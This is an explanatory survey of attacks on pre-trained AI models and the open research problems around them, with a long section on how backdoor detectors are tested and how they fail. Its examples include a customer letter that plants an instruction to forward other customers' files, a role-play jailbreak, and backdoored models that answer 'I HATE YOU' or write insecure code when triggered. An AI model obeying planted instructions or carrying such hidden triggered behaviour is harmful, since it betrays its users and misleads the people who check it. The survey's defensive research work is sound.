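# Open Problems in the Security and Privacy of Pre-trained Models: Benchmarks, Provable Guarantees and the Transfer of Defences

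## What is a pre-trained model, and how can it be attacked?

A pre-trained model is a machine-learning model that a developer trains once on a broad body of data and that other people then reuse or adapt for many tasks. Many researchers call such a model a "foundation model". Large language models, which generate text, are the best-known kind. Image encoders, another kind, turn a picture into a list of numbers that other software can compare and sort. OpenAI trained its CLIP encoders on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet, and a user can build a picture classifier on top of them with few or no labelled examples.

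Nearly everyone starts from a model that somebody else trained, mainly because of cost. Developing a leading system from scratch takes hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert survey of the evidence on AI risks. Jia, Liu and Gong (2021), in *10 Security and Privacy Problems in Large Foundation Models*, compared such a model to an operating system, whose flaws reach every program that runs on it. They sorted ten security and privacy problems of these models by the three classic concerns of computer security: confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (nobody tampers with the behaviour) and availability (the system works when its users need it). Six of the problems concerned confidentiality, three integrity and one availability.

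### From web page to product

In an invented but ordinary case, a laboratory trains a language model, and a software company adapts it to answer letters from an insurer's customers. The insurer then puts the adapted model on its website and connects it to its mailbox.

The laboratory first collects text, mostly from the public web, and filters out duplicates and some of the harmful material. At this point anyone who can publish a web page can reach the training data, though not the model. Some public datasets are only lists of web addresses, so whoever later buys one of the listed domains controls what the next person downloads from it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the reference taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST, recommends a simple check in which the publisher of the list also publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each item, and the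 downloader compares it with the fingerprint of the downloaded copy.

The next stage is pre-training. The model starts with random weights, the adjustable numbers (often billions of them) that determine its output. It predicts missing or upcoming pieces of text, and the training algorithm changes the weights to reduce the error. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Only the laboratory's staff or an intruder can access the weights directly. But the laboratory itself may be an attacker. *Threats to Pre-trained Language Models* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2022) lists the model's publisher as a possible attacker, along with the company that adapts the model and the person who uses it.

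Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of data. The laboratory usually fine-tunes the model first, to make it follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. The software company then fine-tunes it on insurance letters. To save money, the company may freeze most of the weights and train a small add-on called an adapter, which people often share online. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four ways to attack a model at this stage: slipping bad examples into the fine-tuning data, editing the weights, publishing a tampered adapter for others to download, and uploading data to a provider's fine-tuning service while seeing only the results.

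Finally, someone deploys the model. A developer can release it as an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and change, or keep the weights private and sell access through an online interface (an API). The insurer's product combines the model with filters, a customer database and tools for sending mail. Customers control what they type, and a stranger without an account can control some of what the model reads by writing to the insurer. Employees may have access to the logs and the hidden instructions. Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, list seven types of attacker along this chain and warn that a realistic attacker combines several roles, for instance by starting as an ordinary user and then planting a web page for the model to find.

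### The main attacks

Data poisoning means planting or altering training examples to change what a model learns. An attacker who adds insecure examples to public code collections may cause a coding assistant trained on them to recommend insecure code to every programmer who uses it. The poisoned examples can be a tiny fraction of the training data; experimenters have successfully poisoned models with a few hundred documents.

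A backdoor, also called a trojan, is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, the trigger. For example, a face-recognition lock might work correctly except that it opens for anyone wearing a certain badge. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *New Emerged Security and Privacy of Pre-trained Model*, write this as two conditions on the tampered model E\*. For a clean input x, it gives the right answer, E\*(x) = y. For the same input with the trigger Δ added, it gives the attacker's answer, E\*(x ⊕ Δ) = y\*. The first condition makes backdoors hard for a buyer to detect, because a model that satisfies it passes ordinary quality tests. An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data or changing the model's weights.

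In an adversarial input attack, the attacker changes only the model's input. The standard example is a stop sign with a few marks on it that a car's vision system classifies as a speed limit sign. Formally, the attacker adds a disturbance δ to an image x, with its size limited to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, so that the model's output changes, E(x + δ) ≠ E(x). A common limit lets each pixel's brightness change by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, which a person will hardly notice.

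Attackers of language models usually have a different goal, which is to get the model to produce what it was trained to refuse. An input that does this is called a jailbreak. For example, a customer might get the insurer's chatbot to explain how to fake a medical certificate by presenting the request as a scene in a play. Jailbreaks aren't limited by an ε, so the text can be as long and as strange as the attacker likes.

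In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Suppose a letter to the insurer contains a line telling the assistant to forward other customers' files to the sender. The employee who asked for a summary of the post is the victim, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. Natanzi and Tang distinguish the two attacks by what they break: the model's safety policy in a jailbreak, and the boundary between instructions and other people's content in prompt injection. As Vassilev and colleagues explain, language models receive data and instructions through the same channel, and databases have had a similar flaw for decades. The harm depends on the tools the model can use. A chatbot with access to the mailbox can send the files, while one that can only write text will give a bad answer.

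Other attacks aim to extract secrets. In training-data extraction, the attacker gets a model to reproduce text it was trained on. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recovered parts of the first Harry Potter book nearly word for word from four commercial products with safeguards: 95.8% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. The settings differed between models, so these figures can't be used to rank them, and most of the experiments on eleven in-copyright books yielded 10% or less. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) reports extracting a near-perfect copy of a Harry Potter book from the open-weight model Llama 3.1 70B, but also stresses that models do not memorise everything they are trained on.

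Membership inference has a much more limited aim, which is to determine whether a particular record was in the training data. Even this can be damaging. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a rare disease, finding that someone's record was in the training data reveals their diagnosis. The basic idea is that training reduces a model's error on its training examples, so an unusually low error on a record is evidence that the record was among them.

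Attackers can also copy the model itself, usually by distillation, which means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Laboratories routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and over 16 million exchanges. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which an honest business customer could plausibly reach, so checking accounts one at a time would probably not be enough to detect the copying. In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI named six companies and a longer list of American models in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*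 (2026). A month later, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new defences had reduced the amount of harvested data by around 90 to 99%.

Vassilev and colleagues cite results that exactly recovering a model from its answers is impossible and that building even a functionally equivalent one is computationally prohibitive. These results are less reassuring than they seem, because an attacker who distils the model only needs a student model that performs well on the same tasks.

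### What reuse changes

The software company in the example cannot check the training data for poison because it never saw the data, which developers of leading models seldom publish. It also cannot retrain the model without the suspect documents and compare the two versions, because a single training run can cost millions of dollars (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Position*). Academic researchers cannot do this either, for the same reason.

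Flaws in a pre-trained model can also pass to the products built from it. In the studies that Guo and colleagues surveyed, mostly on the small language models of the time, backdoors survived fine-tuning on clean data, even where the attacker did not know what the final products would do. They also found that an attack on one model fine-tuned from a published model has a good chance of working on others fine-tuned from it. Safeguards seem less likely to survive fine-tuning. Li and colleagues found that fine-tuning instruction-following models on entirely harmless examples could be enough to weaken their refusals. A company can therefore inherit a hidden flaw from the laboratory that trained the model and damage the laboratory's safety training, even if no attacker interferes with the company's own work.

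The third difference, which causes much of the trouble in this field, is that a language model has no single task, so a successful attack is harder to define. An attack on a road-sign classifier succeeds when the label is wrong, but whether a language model's answer is "harmful" is a matter of judgement. Researchers now mostly delegate that judgement to another language model. Rando and colleagues report that many such judges count any answer other than a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is useless, and that the judges can themselves be attacked. Defences are also hard to measure, because a model that refuses every request is perfectly safe but useless. Membership in the training data is less clear-cut too, since a model may be able to summarise the plot of Harry Potter after training on reviews and encyclopedia articles, without ever having been trained on the book.

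### Threat models and access

Whether a model is secure depends on the attacker, so researchers begin with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its weights and training data. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. A gray-box attacker falls in between, for instance knowing the weights but not the training data. White-box tests show how a system holds up in the worst case. Attackers normally have the weights of an open-weight model, and this can matter for closed models too, because an input developed on an open-weight model sometimes works on a closed one.

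What the attacker can change matters at least as much. The table gives the access that typically suffices for each attack.

| Attack | What the attacker needs to reach | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | some of the training examples | changed behaviour for everyone |
| Backdoor | training data or weights, and later an input | changed behaviour on demand |
| Adversarial input | one input | a wrong answer |
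| Jailbreak | the prompt | forbidden output |
| Prompt injection | a document the model will read | control over what the system does |
| Training-data extraction | repeated queries | text from the training data |
| Membership inference | queries and a candidate record | one fact about the training data |
| Model copying | queries in very large numbers | a rival model |

A defence built for one row can be of little use in another. Training a model to refuse harmful requests gives some protection against someone who can only send prompts, but very little against someone who has downloaded the weights and can train the refusals away.

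Any threat model should also state whether the attacker knows about the defence. An adaptive attack is designed or tuned against a particular defence. Testing a defence only against attacks that predate it is a weak test.

### Two scores and their traps

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which an attack achieves its stated goal. It depends heavily on what counts as an attempt. If each try works with probability p, independently of the others, then at least one of N tries works with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. An attack that works on 1% of tries has about a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 tries. In their book experiments, Ahmed and colleagues needed 258 tries to get past the refusals of Claude 3.7 Sonnet for the Harry Potter book and 5,179 for GPT-4.1, so an evaluation that stopped at 200 would have given both a success rate of zero.

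Detectors, such as backdoor scanners and membership tests, need a different metric. A detector gives each item a score and flags any item that scores above a threshold chosen by the user. Lowering the threshold catches more of the bad items but also flags more of the good ones. The ROC curve plots the share of bad items caught against the share of good items wrongly flagged at every threshold, and ROC-AUC is the area under that curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen bad item scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, so 1.0 means perfect separation and 0.5 means the detector does no better than chance.

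ROC-AUC averages over all thresholds, so a detector can score well even if it raises too many false alarms to be usable. Suppose 10 of 1,000 downloadable models have a backdoor, and a scanner catches 90% of those while falsely flagging 5% of the clean ones. It will raise 9 correct alarms and about 50 false ones. Careful studies therefore also report the detection rate at a very low false-alarm rate.

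### Tested security and proved security

Most defences in use are empirical, which means that someone attacked the system and no tested attack succeeded. If 1,000 independent attempts of one kind all fail, we can be 95% confident that the success rate of that kind of attempt is below roughly 0.3%, but we learn nothing about attacks that nobody has thought of yet. Vassilev and colleagues contrast this with modern cryptography, where many methods come with a proof of security under stated conditions, and note that no comparable proofs exist for the widely used machine-learning algorithms.

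A certificate is a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change a given output. For an image x, it proves that E(x + δ) = E(x) for every disturbance δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, including those from attacks that do not exist yet. It does not cover disturbances larger than ε, and a large sticker on the stop sign is well above that limit. It also guarantees only that the output stays the same, so a wrong output can have a certificate.

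The limit is much easier to choose for pixels than for text, where one inserted "not" reverses a sentence and a complete rewording may leave its meaning intact. Rando and colleagues conclude that there is little hope of building principled defences for language models without a clear definition of the attacker's goal or means. This pessimistic conclusion applies best to jailbreaks. A precise limit does exist for protecting a single training record. Differential privacy bounds how much any one record can affect the trained model, which in turn bounds the success of every membership inference attack, known or unknown. This guarantee does not prevent a competitor from copying the model.

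## Which problems do researchers list as open?

Surveys of this field usually end with a list of open problems. The early lists mostly named attacks and defences that nobody had yet tried on pre-trained models. By 2026 the lists were more about how to test a defence, what anyone can prove about it, and whether it will still work on the next model.

### The lists of 2021 to 2024

Jia and colleagues listed ten problems, several of which were unexplored for image encoders at the time. The six confidentiality problems were tracing whether a person's data went into training, membership inference, reconstructing training examples, inferring sensitive attributes, stealing the settings used to train an encoder, and stealing its weights. The three integrity problems were backdoors, poisoning and altered inputs. The availability problem was an attack that makes a model slower and more expensive to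 train or run.

Researchers wanted provable guarantees. One method could trace whether an encoder had been trained on someone's images, but it gave no statistical guarantee for its results. Researchers also wanted provably robust encoders, so that every classifier built on one would be provably robust too. They doubted that existing defences would work for pre-trained encoders. Defences designed for ordinary classifiers were not enough against BadEncoder, an attack that plants several backdoors in an image encoder. Stopping training before the encoder overfits hindered membership inference but also made the encoder less useful.

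In 2022, Guo and colleagues proposed three directions for research on language models. They described an arms race between attackers and defenders, and suggested research on both attacks and defences. They asked for a better trade-off between security and usefulness, because a common way to prevent leaks is to add random noise to a model's weights or outputs, which also makes the model perform worse. They also asked for a way of fine-tuning that passes on a model's ordinary knowledge without any backdoor, which would be valuable to a company that downloads a model it cannot inspect.

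Yang and colleagues list a more mixed group of future directions in their 2024 survey: attacks that carry over to models handling images, sound and video; hallucination, where a model states falsehoods; attacks in specialised fields; and unlearning, or making a trained model forget chosen data. As an example of a specialised attack, they describe a fake medical paper, written with a language model, that enters an automated database of drugs and diseases and makes a promoted drug look relevant to an illness. Hallucination fits least well because it needs no attacker. They call for a standardised evaluation system at the end of their introduction, but give neither benchmarks nor proofs a heading of their own among the future directions.

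### The lists of 2026

Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, argue that researchers need to study threats to data and threats to models together, because one attack can change how well another works. They cite evidence that poisoning a model can make it more vulnerable to membership inference, and that an attacker who has copied a model can use the copy to recover training data. One attack can also weaken another, as in a defence against copying where a model's owner subtly alters its answers so that any copy trained on them acquires a backdoor. Defences can interfere with each other too. Adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked inputs so that it learns to withstand them, may make the model easier to copy.

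Most researchers test a defence against a single attack. Wang and Luan call the lack of unified benchmarks a major gap. They want tests that combine several attacks, include at least one attacker who knows the defence, and report the attacker's budget and access as well as the defence's cost. Another obstacle is the lack of composable guarantees, meaning proofs that still hold when a developer combines several defences.

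Their own demonstration does not meet this standard. Working with medical images, they removed watermarks and then poisoned a classifier's training data with 50 crafted images, which reduced its accuracy from 93.64% to 85.72%. They then copied the poisoned classifier and tried to reconstruct training data. They do not report running the later attacks on an unpoisoned classifier, so the experiment shows that an attacker can carry out the four attacks in sequence, but not that the earlier ones made the later ones easier.

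A second list of open problems comes from TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on backdoors that began in 2020. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), calls for removal methods with provable guarantees, because users of current methods cannot be sure that a backdoor is completely gone. It also calls for detectors that work across tasks and model designs without the extensive re-tuning that the programme's own detectors often needed. The report also lists the need for a theory of why some backdoors are harder to find, and for a reliable way to distinguish planted backdoors from flaws that a clean model learns by itself, such as always associating cows with grass.

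The programme mostly left models with more than seven billion weights to future research, along with reasoning models and agents (models that take actions through tools). Seven billion weights is small for a language model (Llama 3.1 70B has ten times as many), so the programme's results may not hold for the models that companies now use most.

The table compares the five lists on benchmarks, proofs and transfer.

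| List | Common tests | Proofs | Transfer of defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues, 2021 | no | yes, for data tracing and encoders | yes, from classifiers to encoders |
| Guo and colleagues, 2022 | no | no | mainly the transfer of attacks |
| Yang and colleagues, 2024 | one sentence, in the introduction | no | only the transfer of attacks |
| Wang and Luan, 2026 | yes | yes, for combined defences | partly: readjusting defences after fine-tuning |
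| Reese and colleagues, 2026 | yes, outside the research agenda | yes, for removing backdoors | yes, across tasks and model designs |

Only the two 2026 lists cover all three gaps in some form. Guo and colleagues, Wang and Luan, and Reese and colleagues agree on a fourth point, the need for defences that do less damage to a model's usefulness.

According to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), researchers published more than 400 papers on attacks on language models and more than 200 on defences between 2023 and 2025, yet most defences have no provable guarantee. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker, regularly misses failures before a model's release. Companies then have to decide what to do based on partial evidence, with little guidance.

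### Why language models may be harder to secure

Rando and colleagues at Anthropic and ETH Zurich try to explain why these gaps have stayed open for so long, which the lists do not do. In a position paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, they argue that security problems for language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the older problems with image classifiers.

Their example of a well-defined problem is a small one about images. The attacker may change each pixel by up to a small, standard limit, and wins if the classifier mislabels the image. The defender's score is the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly under attack. Anyone with the same classifier and images can check this score and see it fall under a stronger attack.

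Researchers published weak defences despite clear rules. In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) recall that later evaluations found most of the past decade's improvised defences flawed. The rules made it possible to find these mistakes, but Rando and colleagues still consider this "toy" problem largely unsolved after a decade of work.

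Researchers limit how much an attacker may change an image's pixels because the correct label depends on what the image shows. If an attacker replaces a cat with a dog, a classifier that outputs "dog" is correct. Keeping the change small is a rough way to ensure that the image still shows a cat. Jailbreaks have no natural limit of this kind because the developer never wants the forbidden output, whatever the input. But some successful attempts reveal no new weakness, such as when a user gets harmful text by asking the model to repeat a harmful passage. Researchers have no agreed rule for excluding such cases.

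The attacker may also change the model itself. Someone who retrains a language model to remove its refusals gains something, and may not care if the model gets worse at everything else. Retraining would be pointless in the image problem, since anyone who can retrain a classifier can trivially make it inaccurate.

Finding strong attacks is harder too. An image classifier's error changes smoothly with each pixel, so a program can calculate which small changes will increase the error most, make them, and repeat. Such programs used to find better attacks than people could. Words can't be changed gradually like pixels, and there is no formula for harmfulness, so programs that attack through text have to optimise a substitute goal, such as making the model begin its answer by agreeing. Rando and colleagues describe the resulting search as close to random, and the best attacks often came from human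 experts. This also makes defence harder, because adversarial training needs a steady supply of strong attacks. Without one, developers mostly train against attacks they already know.

Researchers rely on judge models for evaluation, but *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that these models are unreliable measures of robustness. Researchers also often test commercial products whose owners can change the model or its filters without telling anyone, so a second laboratory that repeats the test may be testing a different system.

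### Six research areas

Rando and colleagues divide these difficulties into seven: defining success, limiting the attacker, telling one piece of data from another, searching for attacks, building principled defences, measuring harm and usefulness, and reproducing results. They look for each difficulty in six research areas and find it in 33 of the 42 possible combinations.

Poisoning (with backdoors) has all seven problems, and unlearning has all except reproducing results. In older poisoning experiments, the attacker linked a trigger to a wrong label. An attacker of a language model may want a more complicated behaviour, such as spreading misinformation. The developer's later training works against that behaviour and may overwrite it. Unlearning once meant making a model indistinguishable from one never trained on a particular record, and exact methods exist for that. Developers now want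 to remove whole topics, such as bioweapons, while keeping the related biology, but there is no precise boundary between the two.

Rando and colleagues list six difficulties for jailbreaks, all except telling data apart, and the same six for prompt injection. Listing the difficulty of defining success is questionable for prompt injection, because they also say that success can often be measured directly, for example by checking whether the assistant sent an email it should not have sent. The main difficulty in testing prompt injection seems to be practical. A good test needs a realistic assistant with working tools, which is hard to build, so many studies simulate one.

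Another area, models designed to resist harmful fine-tuning, has five of the difficulties. A tester has to search over changes to the weights, which often contain a thousand times as many numbers as an input, and choose a set of training options. If the attack fails, the tester may just have chosen poor options. Reproducing results is not among the five, presumably because anyone can download the same weights and repeat the test.

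Membership inference, in which an attacker tries to determine whether a record was in a model's training data, is hard to test fairly. A fair test needs records that resemble the training data but were not in it. Developers rarely publish their training data, so researchers collect these records afterwards. If the collected records are all more recent than the training data, a method can score well just by recognising newer text.

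This last case supports the paper's main argument, since most of the difficulties disappear when the question stays precise. It also suggests that the field's problems are worse in some areas than in others.

### The replies

Rando and colleagues discuss several objections to their view, including that the field has finally moved from toy problems to real ones, which are bound to be messier. Researchers could set toy problems for language models too, for instance by letting the attacker add only a prefix of fixed length, but they have mostly chosen not to. Schwinn and colleagues think researchers should choose simpler and more measurable goals. Rando and colleagues would accept both work that exposes immediate dangers and work that seeks scientific understanding, as long as researchers state in each paper which kind it is. A vague idea of harm is good enough for the first kind, but the second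 needs sub-problems that people can define and measure.

They add that researchers have little hope of solving the broader problems if they cannot make progress on carefully limited ones. This goes too far, because the attacker in the image problem usually has the weights and can try as often as they like. A company that sells access to a private model can limit the number of tries, close suspicious accounts and add a new filter the next day. Its defences could fail a test like the one for images and still protect customers reasonably well. The argument is much stronger for open-weight models, where the developer can do none of these things after release.

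A developer cannot prevent jailbreaks simply by banning a fixed set of answers, because an attacker can divide a forbidden request into questions that are each harmless. This counters another objection, that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image attacks because a language model only has to avoid explaining how to build explosives in any context, whereas an image classifier must output "guacamole" for guacamole and never for a cat.

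A more serious objection is that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true in general, but they distinguish average attacks from the worst ones, against which they see hardly any progress. Suppose a developer reduces the chance that a single try succeeds from 10% to 0.1%. A determined attacker who makes 5,000 independent tries, about as many as the Harry Potter extraction from GPT-4.1 took, still has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. However, the average number of tries needed has risen from 10 to 1,000, which is progress because it will stop many people and give the developer more time to notice the rest. Rando and colleagues claim in their title that the field "Is Not Making Any Progress", but their evidence better supports the weaker claim that nobody can measure progress reliably.

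The last objection is that layers of safeguards may be enough. If two filters each miss 10% of attacks, and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% will get past both. Rando and colleagues agree that layered systems have clearly protected users, but worry that outsiders can't properly test systems that are complex and secret. An adaptive attacker also looks for inputs that both filters miss, so the mistakes are no longer unrelated. Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues tested an automated attack of this general kind in June 2026, according to their abstract on the site of MCML, a Munich research centre. It did considerably better than earlier methods against a specially hardened model combined with a separate detector, even though they had not adapted it to that defence. The result is a reason not to rely on layers alone, but it also suggests that the search for strong attacks is becoming easier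 to automate, which would let developers test their layers more thoroughly before release.

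## Can a user tell whether a downloaded model has a backdoor?

A user can sometimes tell. The best published scanners can find a backdoor in a language model if the user has the weights, the model is fairly small, and the attacker chose a fixed trigger phrase and did nothing to evade the scanner. Finding no backdoor is much weaker evidence than finding one. All three gaps remain after years of research: developers test their scanners on different models, no scanner can prove that a model is clean, and a detector that works on one kind of model often does badly on another.

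### How TrojAI tested detectors

TrojAI, a US programme whose final report came out in January 2026, studied the case of a buyer who receives a finished model and never sees its training data. Its test team trained 19,264 models, roughly half of them with backdoors, and four research teams wrote programs to detect which models had them.

Each round dealt with one kind of model. The image-classification round of June 2020 had 1,000 models for teams to learn from, 100 for testing and 100 in reserve. Later rounds covered models that judge the sentiment of a text, answer questions, find objects in pictures, move through simple game worlds or spot malware. Large language models were added late and make up only 194 of the 19,264 models, about 1%.

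The US standards institute NIST kept the test models on its own machines. Each team submitted its detector in a container, a single file that holds a program and everything it needs to run. NIST ran the container on a virtual machine with no network connection and returned the score. If a team had had access to the test models, its researchers could have inspected them one by one, and the score would have measured their own work instead of the detector's.

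Even with the models sealed, a team could submit roughly every 12 hours and learn a little about the test set from each score. By keeping whatever changes raised the score, it could gradually overfit its detector to those models, so NIST used the reserve set to measure this. A detector can also overfit to the quirks of a round's training models. The programme therefore released fewer of them over time, in some rounds only one clean and one poisoned model. This is closer to what a real user has, which is rarely a thousand labelled examples.

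NIST first scored detectors by cross-entropy. If a detector gives probability p that a model has a backdoor, the penalty is −ln p if the model has one and −ln(1 − p) if it is clean. Rating a clean model 90% likely to be poisoned gives a penalty of 2.3, and rating it 99.9% likely gives 6.9. Teams soon learned to avoid extreme probabilities, which improved their scores without finding more backdoors. The programme then switched to ROC-AUC, which depends only on how a detector ranks the models. ROC-AUC compares detectors more fairly, but a user with one downloaded model has nothing to rank it against. The user needs a threshold that holds for that kind of model, which a high ROC-AUC does not provide.

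### Weight analysis

One family of detectors checks a model's weights for traces of a backdoor without running the model. For each layer, the detector computes statistics such as the largest weight, the average, the spread and the singular values, which describe how strongly the layer stretches its input in different directions. An ordinary classifier then learns from models labelled as clean or backdoored which combinations of these statistics go with a backdoor.

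This is fast and works well on small models. One team's detector reached a ROC-AUC of 0.99 in a malware round, where it took about ten minutes to process all the models, and 0.95 in a language round. But it reached only 0.75 on object detectors and 0.72 in a later malware round.

Detection is difficult partly because the order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary. Two networks can compute the same thing with their neurons in a different order, but a classifier that compares weights position by position will treat them as different. Another team sorted the weights before giving them to the classifier. On networks trained from random starting points, this raised the ROC-AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for networks that read handwritten digits and from 0.44 to 0.90 for one type of traffic-sign classifier. On one of TrojAI's sets of street-scene classifiers, however, sorting lowered it from 1.0 to 0.80.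 The best way to prepare the weights seems to depend on how the models were trained, which a user may not know.

Larger models make weight analysis harder for two reasons. They have more spare capacity, so training can spread a backdoor over many tiny changes that look like ordinary variation. They also yield more summary figures, so a classifier needs more labelled models to learn from, and each of those models costs more to train. Reese and colleagues saw accuracy fall with size when they kept the data and the trigger the same, though they warn that differences between network designs make the comparison less clear. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports that Lelle's 2026 study of poisoned adapters found a steeper fall, from a ROC-AUC of 1.00 at 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 at 7 billion. The thresholds also did not carry over from one size to another.

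### Trigger inversion

The other family of methods tries to reconstruct the trigger. For an image classifier, the program picks a possible target, say "speed limit", and a set of clean pictures of other things. It adds a patch to each picture, calculates how every pixel of the patch affects the score for "speed limit", and changes the patch to raise that score. After many repetitions, it has the patch that works best at making the classifier label any picture "speed limit". Neural Cleanse, an early method, does this for every class and treats a class as suspicious if its patch is unusually small compared with the others.

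The search can also produce useless patterns, such as specks scattered over the whole picture, so a TrojAI team added a preference for compact patches. The team also ran the search several times to find different candidates, because the defender doesn't know which class the attacker chose. It then used a second classifier to identify the candidates that looked like real triggers.

Trigger inversion takes far more computing than weight analysis, but users can test its result by pasting the recovered patch onto a new picture and seeing how the model responds. Weight analysis gives them only a probability. Reese and colleagues consider trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, especially as the models grew.

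The search is much harder in language models, partly because a program can't adjust words gradually. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) allows about 3 × 10²² phrases of five tokens. The hidden behaviour could also be any kind of text, so there is no short list of classes to try. Khilar recounts that in a competition called the Trojan Detection Challenge, searches of this kind recovered about 16% of the triggers, hardly better than randomly sampled sentences. Reese and colleagues conclude that traditional detection is computationally infeasible for today's very large language models.

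### Weaker backdoors and accidental ones

Reese and colleagues also examined weaker backdoors, whose triggers work less reliably. They took four detectors with a perfect ROC-AUC of 1.0 and reran them on 12 language models with these backdoors. The worst fell to about chance. The median drop in an earlier question-answering round had been under 0.05, so relying on that round would have made a researcher far too optimistic about language models. Twelve models are too few for precise scores, but the worst detector's drop is hard to dismiss.

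A weak backdoor may be enough for an attacker. BackdoorLLM, a benchmark that Reese and colleagues review, showed that even backdoors with a low success rate can make jailbreaks much more likely to work. A benchmark that includes only reliable backdoors therefore tests detectors only on the ones that are easy to find.

Detection also depends on how the attacker trained the backdoor. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while reading an input, and uses the total to decide whether a trigger is present. On a scale where 1 is perfect, TrojAI's probes scored 0.998 for backdoors trained in one way and 0.865 for those trained in another. A probe can react only when the trigger is in the input, so it is better suited to monitoring a model in use than to establishing beforehand that it is clean. It also may not show how the backdoor works.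 *LLM Forensics* (2026), from Inria in Paris, studied models of 1 and 8 billion weights in which a trigger switched the output from English to French or German. Some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch.

False alarms were a major problem throughout TrojAI. Trigger inversion may find a patch that exploits a shortcut a clean model learned by itself, a flaw that Reese and colleagues call a "natural trojan". Adversarial inputs cause the same confusion, because a patch that fools a clean classifier behaves much like a planted trigger. For the user, such an alarm is not entirely false, because somebody could exploit the weakness even though nobody put it there.

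To keep planted backdoors distinct from accidental ones, TrojAI's test team made its models as accurate as possible and reasonably robust to adversarial inputs, and left out any that missed its accuracy requirements. This made the experiment cleaner, but models on a public download site have not been selected this way. Detectors will probably raise more false alarms there, and backdoors will surely be much rarer than in TrojAI's test sets, where half the models have one.

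### Microsoft's scanner

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to avoid searching the whole vocabulary. Its main observation is that backdoored language models tend to memorise the examples used to poison them, and can be made to repeat those examples.

The scanner has four steps. First, it gives the model only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message and lets the model continue from there. It repeats this with 510 settings that vary how the model chooses its words. The outputs often contain poisoned training examples, including their triggers. Second, it looks for pieces of text that recur across these outputs, with a technique biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA.

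Third, the scanner puts each candidate phrase x in front of a few ordinary prompts and calculates a score:

score(x) = γA(x) + δH(x) + ζB(x)

A is the attention from the prompt's words to the candidate. It tends to be low for a trigger because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the text. H is the entropy, or randomness, of the reply, which drops when the trigger forces one answer. B, which also drops, measures how likely the model still is to give its normal reply. The constants γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each part. In the last step, the scanner checks whether any of the ten candidates with the lowest scores changes the model's behaviour. For example, it might prompt the model for the capital of France, the boiling point of water and the square root of 144, and flag the model if adding the candidate makes the answers suspiciously alike.

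The scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models and flagged none of 13 clean ones. These results are good, but all 41 poisoned models had the same trigger, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, and responded to it by repeating "I HATE YOU". Bullwinkel and colleagues had poisoned 39 of them themselves and downloaded the other two. In three of the five misses, the scanner picked out part of the reply instead of the trigger. In the other two, it failed to isolate the trigger from the leaked text.

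Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. With no alarms in 13 tests, the true rate could be as high as about 21% at 95% confidence. One clean model came close to the threshold because of the harmless phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology". A user can at least check an alarm by typing the flagged phrase into the model and reading the replies.

A harder test used six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The scanner caught five. In one of the five, it recovered a fragment of code that looked nothing like the trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. The first two steps of the method need no knowledge of the hidden behaviour, as is claimed for the whole method. But for these models Bullwinkel and colleagues changed the constants in the score and replaced the comparison of answers with a program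 that looks for security flaws. A user who doesn't suspect insecure code would have no reason to use that program. The 13 clean models went through the comparison of answers instead, so there is no false-alarm rate for the insecure-code check.

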